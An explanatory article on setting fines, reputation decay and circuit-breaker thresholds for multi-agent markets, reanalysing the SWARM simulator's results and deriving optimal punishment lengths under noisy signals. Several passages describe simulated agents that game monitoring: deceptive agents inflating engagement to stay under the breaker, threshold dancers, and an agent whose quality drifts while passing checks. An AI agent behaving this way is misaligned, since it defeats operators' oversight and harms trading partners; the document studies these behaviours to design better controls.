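# Calibrating sanctions and reputation mechanisms in multi-agent systems

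## What sanctions, reputation and circuit breakers do

A multi-agent system is a group of software agents whose actions affect one another, such as programs that trade, share a resource or compete on behalf of people and firms. When an agent breaks the rules, the system's operator can fine it, lower a public score of its conduct, or suspend it. The operator has to choose settings for each response, such as the size of the fine, how quickly old conduct drops out of the score, and how much misconduct triggers a suspension. Settings that are too lenient leave misconduct profitable, and ones that are too strict can do more damage than the misconduct would have done.

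In a hypothetical market, ten agents buy and sell spreadsheet cleaning at 10 credits a job. Each job uses 6 credits of the seller's computing time, and a clean spreadsheet is worth 15 credits to the buyer, so an honest job gains the seller 4 credits and the buyer 5. One seller starts returning files untouched. It keeps all 10 credits from each job, 6 more than it would gain from honest work, and the buyer loses 10.

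A fine of 30 credits takes back the 10-credit price of one such job and another 20 credits. But the seller stays in the market, and the next buyer gets no warning.

The operator could instead publish a reputation score, a number that summarises an agent's past conduct and affects who deals with it or what it may do. Suppose the seller's score drops from 0.9 to 0.6, and it loses two honest jobs a week because buyers with a choice go elsewhere. The drop costs it 8 credits a week for as long as buyers hold the lower score against it. That period depends partly on the retention factor, λ, the share of a score carried over from one period to the next. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the simplest version in their simulator, SWARM, which multiplies every score by λ at the end of each period. A value of 1 means no decay.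 At 0.95, an old score loses half its value in about 14 periods; at 0.85, in a little over four. They use decay to stop agents from coasting on past good conduct, but it also makes old offences matter less, because it shrinks the gap between the cheat's score and its rivals' scores.

A suspension takes the seller out of the market. The operator can automate suspensions with a circuit breaker, a rule that temporarily stops an agent or a whole market when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The SWARM breaker freezes an agent for a fixed number of periods when either the estimated harmfulness of its interactions or its number of violations passes a limit. A frozen seller cannot cheat anyone, but it also cannot do honest jobs, each of which would have created a combined 9 credits of value for the buyer and seller.

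All of these are sanctions, meaning any disadvantage that an operator imposes on an agent because the operator judges that the agent broke a rule. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adds limits on what an agent can do, such as cutting off its communication channels, its shared memory or its access to particular tools. It also describes grades of exclusion, in which an operator can restrict an agent to low-value dealings under closer watch, remove it for a fixed period, or bar it permanently.

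### Deterring, steering and stopping

A sanction can prevent harm through deterrence, where agents commit fewer violations because they expect to be penalized. It can also steer trade away from an offender whose conduct has not changed, or stop the offender from acting. An operator who sees violations fall after a rule change cannot tell from the total alone which of these happened, and the difference matters for setting the sanction's parameters.

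Much of reputation's effect comes from steering buyers away from sellers with poor records. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2005), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, reconstructed the feedback histories of 819 eBay sellers of coins, laptops and soft toys. They used the number of feedback comments as a proxy for sales, and could only follow sellers who had survived long enough to enter the sample. Among laptop sellers, weekly sales growth averaged about 7% in the four weeks before the first negative rating and about minus 7% in the four weeks after it. Later negative ratings had much less effect on sales, and they arrived 25% faster than the first. One explanation is that the seller had already become worse and buyers were finding out. Another is that a seller with a spotless record has a lot to protect, and takes less care once the record is spoiled. If the second explanation is right, a reputation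 penalty can weaken deterrence even as it steers buyers away.

Suspending an agent prevents harm by stopping it from acting. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of law enforcement, call this incapacitation and give prison and the loss of a driver's licence as examples. A suspension meant only to incapacitate should last as long as the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of keeping the agent out. Its length should not depend on how likely the operator was to catch the agent, whereas a fine meant to deter has to be larger when offenders are harder to catch. Suspension also works on agents that the threat of a sanction would not deter.

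### When a penalty deters

Suppose a violation is worth *g* to an agent, the operator sanctions it with probability *p*, and the sanction costs the agent *s*. An agent that compares expected costs and gains will comply when

*g* < *p* × *s*

In the spreadsheet market, *g* is 6. If the operator inspects one job in four and always recognises a cheat, a fine of 20 credits has an expected cost of 5, so cheating still pays. Increasing the fine to 30 raises the expected cost to 7.5, which makes cheating unprofitable.

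The operator will often not know *g*, because it depends on the seller's private costs. Polinsky and Shavell use the harm instead of *g*, setting the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection. Leaving a file untouched deprives the buyer of 15 credits of value, so with one inspection in four the fine would be 60 credits. With this fine, an agent commits a violation only if it gains more than the victim loses.

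For a reputation penalty, *s* is the total profit on the trades the agent later loses. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a paper on markets of autonomous agents, compares that future profit with what the agent could take now. It points out that the penalty is weak where anyone can register an identity, because an owner can abandon a disgraced agent and start another at relatively low cost. The old agent's score may fall to zero, but the owner then loses only what it costs to build a new reputation.

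Mistakes weaken the condition from both sides. A false negative is a violation that goes unsanctioned, and a false positive is a sanction on an agent that did not break the rule. The effect of false negatives is obvious enough, since they lower the expected cost of cheating. False positives raise the expected cost of honesty, and what deters an agent is the difference between the two. If an inspection clears a share *a* of the cheats it examines and condemns a share *b* of the honest jobs, the condition in Polinsky and Shavell's survey becomes

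*g* < *p* × (1 − *a* − *b*) × *s*

If the spreadsheet inspector misses 20% of cheats and wrongly flags 10% of honest work, the fine of 30 has a deterrent value of 5.25 credits. This is less than the 6 credits the seller gains by cheating, so cheating is profitable again. Raising the fine to 35 increases the deterrent value to about 6.1 credits, just enough to make cheating unprofitable.

All of this assumes that agents respond to expected cost, and some do. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024) with Q-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions are rewarded. The agents had learned to keep prices high without any agreement to do so. When the researchers added a penalty for pricing above the market average, collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and came close to zero at the highest values. A scripted agent, by contrast, is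 a simulated agent that follows fixed rules whatever the penalty, so a larger fine takes more from it each time without deterring it.

Polinsky and Shavell note that behaviour depends on the perceived probability and size of a sanction, whatever the true figures are. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends hiding the trigger conditions of circuit breakers that protect a shared resource, so that agents cannot game them. This makes sense if the aim is to stop a surge in use. But an agent that does not know a threshold exists cannot adjust its conduct to stay under it, so an operator who also wants deterrence has to disclose at least that there is a limit and what happens to agents that cross it.

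### What strictness costs

An operator has to weigh the harm that a stricter setting prevents against the innocent agents it punishes, the trade it suppresses, the enforcement it requires and the honest agents it drives away.

In the spreadsheet market, the first of these problems leads to the last. With the fine at 35 credits and the error rates above, an honest seller expects to lose 0.875 credits per job to false positives, more than a fifth of its 4-credit profit. A seller that always does the work but makes only half a credit per job now loses money, so it leaves. A seller with the same thin margin that cares only about its balance can stay and cheat, because cheating still brings it 10 credits against an expected fine of 7. The stricter fine deters the seller it was designed for, but among sellers with thin margins it drives out honest ones while a dishonest one stays in business. Polinsky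 and Shavell make the general point that mistaken convictions discourage people from useful activity.

Sanctions reduce trade when suspended agents cannot do jobs, and also when wary agents that remain active decline them. Idowu and colleagues warn that aggressive penalties for collusion may produce a chilling effect, in which agents avoid legitimate cooperation because it resembles collusion. People behave similarly when liability depends on fault and courts make mistakes, often taking excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found at fault.

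Enforcement costs money, and in 1968 the economist Gary Becker pointed out an apparent way to save on it. Since deterrence depends on the product of *p* and *s*, an authority can inspect less and fine more. The spreadsheet operator could inspect one job in forty with a fine of 300, keep the expected cost at 7.5 credits, and save nine-tenths of its inspections. Polinsky and Shavell's survey gives several reasons to stop well short of that. Agents (or their owners) may dislike risk, and a single mistaken fine of 300 would wipe out an honest seller's profit on 75 jobs. Offenders may also be unable to pay. The survey's remedy, written with firms and employees in mind, is to charge the principal for whatever the agent cannot cover. SWARM includes another, a deposit that agents put down before trading and partly forfeit if they break a rule. Finally, if late delivery and theft both carry the maximum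 fine, a seller that is going to be late anyway has no reason not to steal. Penalties that rise with the harm avoid this, but they deter small offences less.

### Calibration

Calibration means choosing these numbers to balance the harm they prevent against the losses they cause, rather than to eliminate every violation. The Encyclopedia of Law and Economics summarises Becker's argument that crime and fighting it are both costly, so society's total loss is smallest when some crime remains. The same holds for an agent market, provided the operator counts everyone's losses, including those of people outside the market.

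The right values for the same rule differ between markets, partly because the effect of a given error rate depends on how many agents cheat. Suppose a circuit breaker suspends 90% of cheats and wrongly suspends 5% of honest agents. In a population of 100 with 20 cheats, it suspends 18 cheats and 4 honest agents. With 2 cheats, it suspends about 2 cheats and 5 honest agents, so most of the agents it suspends have done nothing wrong. A threshold that suits a market with many cheats may therefore be a poor one for the same market after they have left.

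How agents respond matters at least as much. If they respond to a severe penalty by avoiding violations, it can take little from them in total, because few ever incur it. If they do not, violations continue at the same rate and the operator collects the penalty repeatedly. Stricter settings then help only to the extent that they steer or stop offenders. This is one reason to be careful with results such as Aiersilan and Savitt's finding that strict governance cut total payoffs by over 40% without improving safety.

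### Language-model agents and simulated markets

Agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have prompted much of the recent interest in these questions. Reid and colleagues describe such an agent as a language model inside a software loop: the model plans a next step, the software carries it out using tools such as web access, code or a payment service, and the model reads the result and plans again. The owner gives instructions in ordinary language without specifying each action.

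That design makes the response to a sanction hard to predict. A language model has no built-in stake in its credit balance. A fine may affect its behavior if its instructions mention fines or its record of earlier rounds shows that it paid one. Reid and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a prompt can also change how these models behave. They add that dismissal and legal liability, which restrain human employees, do not apply to agents with transient identities. Owners can also run many copies of one agent, all with the same flaws, so a threshold that wrongly triggers on one honest copy may well do so on all of them at once.

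There is little evidence from live markets. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents. Researchers therefore build artificial markets, which they can run again with a single number changed. They can also record which agents broke a rule and count how often the system punished agents that had complied or missed those that hadn't. A real operator has only imperfect signs of misconduct, such as complaints and failed checks.

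## A simulated economy with taxes, audits, reputation decay and circuit breakers

SWARM is one of these artificial markets. Aiersilan and Savitt tested seven scenarios (combinations of agents and rules), each with five random seeds (starting points for the program's random-number generator). Besides the 40% loss of payoffs under strict governance, they report that charging agents for the harm they caused lowered the combined payoff from +262 to −67. Both results depend on how the simulator scores conduct and adds up payoffs, and checking the arithmetic makes both look weaker.

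### From signals to payoffs

SWARM does not label an interaction good or bad. It estimates the probability *p* that the interaction was beneficial, using four signals: how much progress the agent made on the task, how often it had to redo the work, how often a verifier rejected the work, and how much engagement the interaction drew. The simulator weights the signals and adds them into a proxy score, *v̂*, which runs from −1 to +1. By default, task progress has a weight of 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each. A logistic curve then turns the score into a probability:

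*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k* × *v̂*))

The constant *k* sets how sharply the probability responds to the score and is 2 in the main runs. A score of zero gives a probability of one half.

Suppose a job rates 0.8 for task progress and 0.3 on each of the other three signals, all on a scale from −1 to +1. The proxy score is 0.4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.50, which gives *p* = 0.73 and an estimated probability of harm of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. Toxicity is the average estimated probability of harm over all the interactions that agents accepted, so a market consisting only of such jobs would have a toxicity of 0.27.

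The payoffs use the same probability. In the baseline scenario a good interaction is worth 2 to the two parties together and a bad one costs them 1, so the example has an expected surplus of 0.73 × 2 − 0.27 × 1 = 1.19. A bad interaction also does 2 units of harm to others, which makes the expected outside harm 0.27 × 2 = 0.54. Each party's payoff is then

share of surplus − taxes and penalties − *ρ* × expected outside harm + reputation bonus

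plus or minus whatever price one party pays the other. The number *ρ* is the fraction of the outside harm that the operator charges to a party. If *ρ* is zero, there are no taxes or bonuses and the parties split the surplus evenly, each of them gets about 0.60.

Welfare in SWARM is the sum of these payoffs over all agents, so it includes harm to outsiders only to the extent set by *ρ*. It excludes tax revenue because the equations subtract the tax from the agents' payoffs and credit it to nobody.

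The probabilities are rough and depend heavily on *k*. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that they have not calibrated the curve against outcomes judged by people. With *k* at 3 instead of 2, the estimated toxicity of the job in the example would be 0.18 instead of 0.27 for the same work. SWARM's project page treats toxicity above 0.3 as a sign of serious problems, but that threshold, like any other in the simulator, is only meaningful for a particular *k* and set of weights. A score with a minimum of −1 cannot produce a probability below 0.12 when *k* is 2, yet the paper's sensitivity table gives averages of 0.098 and 0.034 for adversarial agents, so some part of that table must use a different scale.

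### The agents and the rules

The simulator has seven types of agent. Honest agents average 0.8 on task progress and vary little. Opportunists average 0.4, vary widely, and typically have to redo their work about once per job. Adversarial agents make negative progress because they aim to do damage. An adaptive version behaves well after a suspension just long enough to bring its score back up, then resumes doing damage. Cautious agents deal only with partners whose records are spotless, and some of them also copy what a partner did last time. Threshold dancers try to keep their scores just on the safe side of the circuit breaker.

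Deceptive agents make almost no progress on the task but keep engagement high and rework low. If such an agent gets top marks on both signals and a neutral mark from the verifier, its proxy score is 0.4 and its estimated toxicity is 0.31. A breaker that trips at 0.35 would let it trade indefinitely without finishing a job. Aiersilan and Savitt also tried weights of 0.8 for task progress, 0.1 for engagement and 0.05 for each of the other signals. With these weights, the same agent would have an estimated toxicity of 0.43, and the breaker would freeze it. In this case, the operator can do more by changing the score's weights than by moving the threshold.

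SWARM gives an operator six rules: a tax on each transaction, random audits, reputation decay, a circuit breaker, a deposit that agents forfeit for bad conduct, and a detector for pairs of agents that appear to be exploiting others together. The SWARM software page lists drawbacks for some of these. For example, reputation decay punishes bad actors but also gradually lowers the standing of honest ones.

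### Taxes, audits and reputation decay

Aiersilan and Savitt started from their strict-governance scenario, which has a 10% tax, a 25% chance of an audit and a circuit-breaker threshold of 0.35. They then changed the first four rules one at a time. Each figure below is an average over five seeds.

| Rule | Setting | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | 0% | 0.294 | 136 |
| | 10% | 0.300 | 109 |
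| | 30% | 0.313 | 72 |
| Audit probability | 0 | 0.299 | 112 |
| | 0.25 | 0.300 | 109 |
| | 0.50 | 0.300 | 107 |
| Retention factor λ | 0.70 | 0.303 | 108 |
| | 0.95 | 0.295 | 114 |
| | 1.00 (no decay) | 0.292 | 118 |

The tax had the largest effect. At 30% it cut welfare nearly in half, and toxicity rose slightly. Aiersilan and Savitt call the lost welfare a pure deadweight loss, meaning value that is destroyed instead of moved to someone else. Their equations cannot establish this, because they leave the tax revenue out of total welfare. In a real market the operator could spend that money on inspections or hand it back. A companion run suggests that much of the measured loss is uncounted revenue. In that run, a 15% tax reduced welfare from 165 to 140, a fall of 15%, which is about what the tax would take if trade carried on unchanged. The main sweep is harder to explain, since a 10% tax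 reduced welfare by 20%. One possible reason is that the payoff equations allow for a tax on both parties to a deal.

Audits made almost no difference. Raising the audit probability from zero to 50% changed toxicity by about 0.001 and welfare by 5, while the standard deviation of welfare across the five seeds was 11 to 12. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that low audit rates may already deliver all the deterrence available, or that the penalties may be too weak. The first explanation cannot be right, because toxicity was almost the same with no audits. Heavier penalties would not have changed anything either, because the agents in these runs are scripted.

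Welfare was highest and toxicity lowest without reputation decay (λ = 1), but the differences were modest. Welfare was 10 higher than at λ = 0.70, where the standard deviation was also 10. The toxicity difference of 0.011 is somewhat clearer, with standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.004. Some of the welfare gain comes from the payoff formula, which includes the agent's own reputation score. Decay shrinks positive scores every period, so it lowers measured welfare even if agents trade the same way.

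The paper's explanation is that decay discourages cooperative agents who rely on the trust they have built up, but these agents are scripted and cannot become discouraged. More likely, decay blurs the records that cautious agents use to choose partners, which would let more bad interactions through. The sweep has little bearing on theories of reputation memory, because those mostly concern agents that adjust their conduct to how long others will remember it.

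### Charging agents for outside harm

The fifth sweep varied *ρ*, the fraction of outside harm charged to each party. Toxicity was 0.315 with the same standard deviation at every setting, while welfare fell steadily.

| *ρ* | Welfare |
|---|---|
| 0 | 262 |
| 0.1 | 229 |
| 0.3 | 163 |
| 0.5 | 97 |
| 0.7 | 31 |
| 1.0 | −67.5 |

Welfare drops by a constant 33 for every 0.1 added to *ρ*. This steady drop would occur if the agents carried out the same interactions in every run while the program subtracted a growing charge. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that full internalisation, in which agents bear the whole cost of the harm they do, makes the market unsustainable at this level of harm.

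However, the payoff equations in the paper's appendix subtract *ρ* times the whole outside harm from each of the two parties' payoffs. Welfare therefore counts the harm twice at *ρ* = 1 and leaves it out at *ρ* = 0.

The published welfare totals are consistent with both parties being charged for the full harm. At a toxicity of 0.315 and a harm of 2 per bad interaction, the expected harm is 0.63 per interaction. If both parties pay it, raising *ρ* from 0 to 1 lowers welfare by 1.26 per interaction. The reported total fell by 330, which implies about 262 interactions. With the baseline payoffs, the average surplus is 1.055 per interaction, so welfare at *ρ* = 0 would be about 276. Aiersilan and Savitt report 262, and a 5% tax, the rate in several of the scenarios, would account for the difference. If the program had charged the harm only once, the same drop would require about 523 interactions,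 and welfare at *ρ* = 0 would be around 550, twice the reported figure.

The welfare total counts the harm exactly once only at *ρ* = 0.5, where each party pays half. That total, +97, is the better estimate of what the market is worth to everyone, including outsiders. It applies to the whole sweep because the agents did the same things in every run and the charge only moved the cost around. The market in this sweep therefore produces more value than harm. Measured welfare falls from +262 to −67 because the total ignores the harm at one end of the sweep and counts it twice at the other.

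The SWARM project page fits this reading, since it describes *ρ* of 0.5 and above as "full externality pricing". The page also reports a "purity paradox", where populations in which only 20% of agents were honest achieved 55% higher welfare than entirely honest ones. SWARM's developers call this a measurement artefact that disappears at *ρ* of 0.5 or more. An operator who judged rules only by agents' payoffs, with *ρ* at zero, could prefer a mostly dishonest market.

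### Where to set the circuit breaker

The breaker is the one rule in these runs that clearly changed toxicity, because it removes even scripted agents from the market.

| Breaker threshold | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

The results at 0.65 and 0.80 are identical to the last published digit. Either the breaker never tripped on toxicity at those settings, or it froze the same agents at the same times in both. Either way, an operator who lowered the threshold from 0.80 to 0.65 would have made the rule stricter without changing the results.

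At 0.20 the breaker did worse than at 0.35 on both measures. The paper's sensitivity table suggests why. With the default weights, honest agents have an average *p* of 0.742, which is a toxicity of 0.258. A threshold of 0.20 is below that toxicity, so the breaker would freeze honest agents along with everyone else. Freezing everyone does not improve the mix of agents who remain. Toxicity at 0.20 was close to its level with a breaker that hardly operated, but the volume of trade changed. A threshold of 0.35 lies between the average toxicity of honest agents and that of the worst agents, so the breaker can freeze the worst agents and leave typical honest ones active.

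The best threshold therefore depends on the weights in the proxy score. Aiersilan and Savitt report that the ranking of honest and adversarial agents stays the same when they change the weights, and they take this as evidence that the method is robust. The ranking does hold, but the agents' average toxicity changes. With equal weights on all four signals, honest agents average 0.319, just under the 0.35 threshold, so an ordinary run of bad luck could get one frozen. With the heavy weighting on task progress, their average falls to 0.135, and a threshold of 0.20 might work well. An operator who changes the scoring formula has to set the breaker's threshold again.

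The choice between thresholds of 0.35 and 0.65 depends on how much a harmful interaction hurts people outside it. The stricter setting lowers the agents' combined payoff by 38, and the payoff formula gives a rough estimate of how many harmful interactions this prevents. In the strict scenario, a good interaction adds 2.5 to the payoff and a bad one subtracts 1.5. At a toxicity of 0.300, the average interaction yields 1.30, so a total of 109 implies about 83 interactions, of which 25 were harmful. The same calculation for a threshold of 0.65 gives about 123 interactions, of which 40 were harmful. The stricter breaker therefore prevents about 15 harmful interactions for a payoff reduction of 38, so it is worth having if each would have done more than about 2.5 units of outside harm.

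In the strict scenario that harm is valued at 3, which makes 0.35 the better breaker setting. In the baseline scenario it is valued at 2, and the looser breaker would be better. These are only estimates, because they leave out taxes, audit costs and reputation bonuses, and assume that the reported welfare in this scenario excludes outside harm.

On the same estimate, a threshold of 0.20 allows about 33 interactions, 11 of them harmful. It prevents 14 more harmful interactions than 0.35 does, simply because it leaves so little trade, but gives up 70 in payoffs. This makes sense only if each harmful interaction does at least about 5 units of damage. If each did that much damage, the market would do more harm than good at either threshold, and the operator should close it.

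The sweep tested only five thresholds, so the best value could be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.50. Toxicity also did not fall steadily as the breaker got stricter. It was slightly higher at 0.50 than at 0.65, though the difference is well within the variation between seeds.

### The cost of strict governance

The finding that strict rules cut payoffs by 40% without improving safety comes from comparing two scenarios. The baseline had a toxicity of 0.300 and a welfare of 181, and the strict scenario had the same toxicity and a welfare of 109. But the scenarios also have different mixes of agents and different payoffs. At a toxicity of 0.300, an average interaction yields 1.10 before taxes in the baseline and 1.30 in the strict scenario, and a harmful interaction does 2 units of outside damage in one and 3 in the other. There is therefore no way to tell how much of the 40% drop the rules caused.

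The sweeps are a better guide because they change one rule in one market. Abolishing the 10% tax raised welfare by 25% and reduced toxicity slightly. Loosening the breaker from 0.35 to 0.65 raised welfare by 35% but also raised toxicity from 0.300 to 0.327, an increase of several times its standard error. So the strict package did make the market safer than it would have been without a working breaker. The sweeps support dropping the tax and, if outside harm is serious enough, keeping the breaker, whereas an operator who relied on the headline result might scrap the whole package.

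In the adversarial red-team scenario, which had many bad agents, trade stopped altogether partway through. Aiersilan and Savitt write that the safety mechanisms eventually shut the system down, with agents locked out of the market. Average toxicity was 0.308, hardly worse than the baseline, because periods without interactions add nothing to the average. Total welfare was 110. According to the SWARM software page, a demonstration version collapses at around period 12, the tipping point lies between 37.5% and 50% adversarial agents, and tuning the rules delays the collapse without preventing it. The circuit breaker acts on one agent at a time, but freezing enough agents has much the same effect as a market-wide trading halt.

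### Agents that stay just below the threshold

With any fixed threshold, an agent can work out how much harm it can do without being frozen. If the breaker is set at 0.35 and honest agents average 0.258, an agent that holds its toxicity at 0.349 causes about nine more harmful interactions per hundred than an honest one, and the breaker never stops it. Lowering the threshold reduces this excess harm but makes honest agents more likely to be frozen after a bad run, so the operator has to trade false negatives against false positives.

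Aiersilan and Savitt built a scenario around such agents. It had the highest welfare of the seven scenarios, at 355, and a toxicity of 0.353, and it failed their success criteria on every seed. They interpret this as proof that agents exploit binary thresholds, and say that these agents stay just under a freeze threshold of about 0.35.

The configuration table contradicts this, because it lists the breaker in that scenario at 0.80. An agent that kept just under 0.80 would have an estimated toxicity of nearly 0.8. The threshold in the strict scenario is 0.35, which is also close to the average toxicity of the whole dancer market, including other agents' interactions. The appendix gives a third version, in which dancers aim for a *p* slightly above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, that would make them less toxic than the average honest agent.

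The most likely explanation for the high welfare is that a breaker at 0.80 hardly restrained anyone. Moving the threshold between 0.65 and 0.80 made no difference in the sweep, and agents trade a lot when there is little enforcement. If the scenario also didn't charge for outside harm, as its configuration suggests, the welfare figure of 355 would not reflect any of the damage. The rule itself implies that agents could exploit a tight threshold if they knew where it was, but the scenario provides little evidence of how well they could do so.

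A charge that rises with estimated harm leaves no such safe zone. At *ρ* = 0.5 and an outside harm of 2, an agent that let its toxicity drift from 0.26 to 0.35 would pay 0.09 more on every interaction. Aiersilan and Savitt recommend this kind of continuous response over all-or-nothing freezes. The charge still relies on the proxy score, so a deceptive agent with good engagement and little rework would be undercharged, just as it escapes the breaker.

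The operator can also watch how an agent's record changes over time. In a companion run, a simulated agent took part in 579 interactions over 20 periods. It first built up a good record, then let its quality drift, and finally settled at a low level, having cut its costs by 98%. It passed the conventional pass/fail checks throughout, including its acceptance rate and a benchmark test, but the decline showed up in each of four continuous measures, including the trend in toxicity and the variance in quality.

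### Agents that respond

One limitation Aiersilan and Savitt list is that most agents in the main runs are scripted. The effect is clearest in the sweep over *ρ*, where toxicity stayed at exactly 0.315 as the charge rose from zero to twice the harm done.

The simulation's design therefore excludes deterrence, so its results are not evidence that audits or charges fail to deter. The results can still show what happens when a breaker removes agents or when cautious agents avoid partners with poor records.

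One companion experiment in Mesa, a general toolkit for simulating populations of agents, let agents adjust how good a proposal had to look before they accepted it. With *ρ* at 1, toxicity was 34% lower and welfare 137% higher than with fixed acceptance thresholds. The welfare gain was about 11 standard deviations, mostly because such simulations vary little between runs.

However, toxicity counts only accepted interactions, so it falls when agents reject the worst proposals, even if the agents making those proposals behave exactly as before. Lower toxicity among pickier agents is therefore not evidence of deterrence, because it could come from steering alone. Aiersilan and Savitt also report markets in which learning agents could improve their quality after a rejection. Welfare recovered substantially in these markets, and they did better than the non-adaptive ones at every level of *ρ*.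 This is closer to deterrence, since the agents changed their behavior to avoid a loss. But that loss was a refused deal, and it remains open whether a fine of similar size would have had the same effect.

The double charge could also distort what adaptive agents learn. With the baseline payoffs, an interaction produces more value than harm if *p* is above 0.60. When both parties are charged for the whole harm, their combined payoff is positive only if *p* is above 0.71. If the Mesa run used the same equations, agents guided by their payoffs would have had reason to refuse interactions with *p* between 0.60 and 0.71, even though these produce more value than harm. The average honest agent, at 0.742, would have been only slightly above the higher threshold. In that case, some of the 137% gain came from avoiding losses that existed only because the program counted the harm twice.

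Aiersilan and Savitt also ran three small experiments with language-model agents, using models released in 2024. Agents based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, made 305 proposals, about eight times as many as the scripted agents, but earned almost the same payoffs (0.544 against 0.551). In 54 episodes with two Claude models, the researchers gave agents adversarial instructions and checked whether behaviour got worse. None of their 19 statistical comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing, but the sample was so small that this is weak evidence that nothing changed. In a market with deceptive partners, GPT-4o mini turned down about 73 of 80 opportunities to trade. Such an agent causes little harm but also creates little value, so a market full of them would appear very safe if toxicity were the only measure.

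The Claude experiment also revealed a source of false positives. Agents instructed to be careful about safety scored slightly worse on toxicity than agents without that instruction, because the scoring formula counted their cautious, watchful language as a lack of cooperation. Under a strict circuit breaker, they would have been closer to suspension than less careful agents.

The three experiments show that SWARM can score language-model agents and apply its rules to them, but none shows how the same agents responded when a fine increased or a threshold changed.

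## How long to punish when cheating is seen only through noise

Most agents in the SWARM runs could not change their behavior when a penalty changed. Game theorists usually study players who can, and who weigh each round's gain against what they would lose later. If such players saw each other's actions perfectly, a harsh punishment would do no harm, because nobody would trigger it. When they see only a noisy signal, they will sometimes punish a player who did nothing wrong, so a longer punishment does some harm even when it deters all cheating.

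### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked this out for a cartel. The firms sell identical products and have agreed to limit output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output. Demand also varies at random, so a low price could mean that a rival has overproduced or only that demand fell.

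The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all switch to the larger output that each would choose if only the current period mattered. They keep producing that much for a fixed number of periods, regardless of the price, and then restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds if the firm's expected loss from that extra risk is at least as large as its gain.

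In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm can work out that its rivals have no reason to. When the price falls below the trigger, they all know that weak demand caused it, but they start a price war anyway, so every punishment in the model is a false positive. If they didn't respond to low prices, firms could overproduce without being punished, and the agreement would collapse. Green and Porter showed that recurring price wars can be part of a working cartel, whereas economists had often read them as failed attempts to form one.

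Green and Porter thought the American rail freight industry of the 1880s was an example. With figures close to Porter's estimates for that industry, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling below the trigger, and a price war lasts ten weeks. Price wars therefore happen about once a year and take up a fifth of the time. The estimates come from market data, and Green and Porter call them only presumptive evidence that the railways behaved this way.

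Cooperation in a cartel benefits only the firms, since their customers gain from price wars. The payoffs below also count only the players. The firms have to punish everyone because they can't single out a suspect, whereas a marketplace operator can usually suspend just the agent with the bad signal.

### The shortest punishment that deters

A simplified version of the game shows how long a punishment should be. A player earns *r* in each period of cooperation and nothing during a punishment. A player that cheats earns an extra *g* in that period. A bad signal, which starts a punishment of *T* periods, appears with probability *e* if the player cooperates and *e* + *q* if it cheats. The discount factor *d* is the value today of one unit of payoff next period.

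Let *V* be the total discounted value of being in a cooperative period. The player earns *r* now. If the signal is good, it is in the same position next period. If the signal is bad, it first waits *T* periods with no income, which shrinks the value of what follows by a factor of *d*ᵀ. So

*V* = *r* + *d* × [(1 − *e*) × *V* + *e* × *d*ᵀ × *V*]

which gives

*V* = *r* / (1 − *d*(1 − *e*) − *e* × *d*ᵀ⁺¹)

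Cheating raises the probability of a punishment by *q*. The punishment starts next period and costs the player (1 − *d*ᵀ) × *V*, so the player cooperates if

*g* ≤ *d* × *q* × (1 − *d*ᵀ) × *V*

Suppose *r* and *g* are both 1, *d* is 0.9, *e* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.6. An honest player then gets a bad signal one time in ten, and a cheat gets one seven times in ten. The table gives *V* assuming that everyone cooperates, which they will do only if the expected loss from cheating is at least 1.

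| Length of punishment (*T*) | Value of cooperating (*V*) | Expected cost of cheating | Share of time spent in punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.17 | 0.50 | 9% |
| 2 | 8.54 | 0.88 | 17% |
| 3 | 8.04 | 1.18 | 23% |
| 5 | 7.31 | 1.62 | 33% |
| 10 | 6.30 | 2.22 | 50% |
| Permanent | 5.26 | 2.84 | all of it, eventually |

Punishing for one or two periods is not enough to deter cheating. Three periods are enough, and the value of cooperating is then about 8.0, compared with 10 if signals were perfect. Permanent punishment also deters cheating, but it reduces the value to about 5.3 because an honest player eventually gets a bad signal. Punishing for longer than three periods increases the losses from false positives without preventing any more cheating, so the best punishment is the shortest one that deters it.

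The spreadsheet seller from the earlier example earns 4 credits from an honest job and 6 more by cheating. With one job per period and the same signals and discount factor, the operator would have to suspend the seller for five periods, because its gain from cheating is larger relative to its honest income.

Longer punishments cannot make up for every weakness in the signal. In the table, a cheater's expected loss is only 2.84 even when punishment is permanent, so it would not deter a player who stood to gain 3. If cheating raised the chance of a bad signal by less than about 21 percentage points, no length of punishment would deter a player who stood to gain 1. More frequent false alarms also weaken deterrence, because they reduce the value of the cooperation that cheating puts at risk. If *e* were 0.2, with *q* still 0.6, the punishment would have to last four periods and *V* would fall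 to 6.2.

If the operator could set the punishment's length exactly, to a fraction of a period, the player would lose *g*/*q* for each bad signal, just enough to make cheating pointless. An honest player gets a bad signal with probability *e*, so it would lose *g* × *e*/*q* per period to false positives, which is one-sixth of its income in the example. Neither the length of the punishment nor the discount factor appears in this expression. To reduce the loss further, the operator has to improve the signal or make cheating less tempting.

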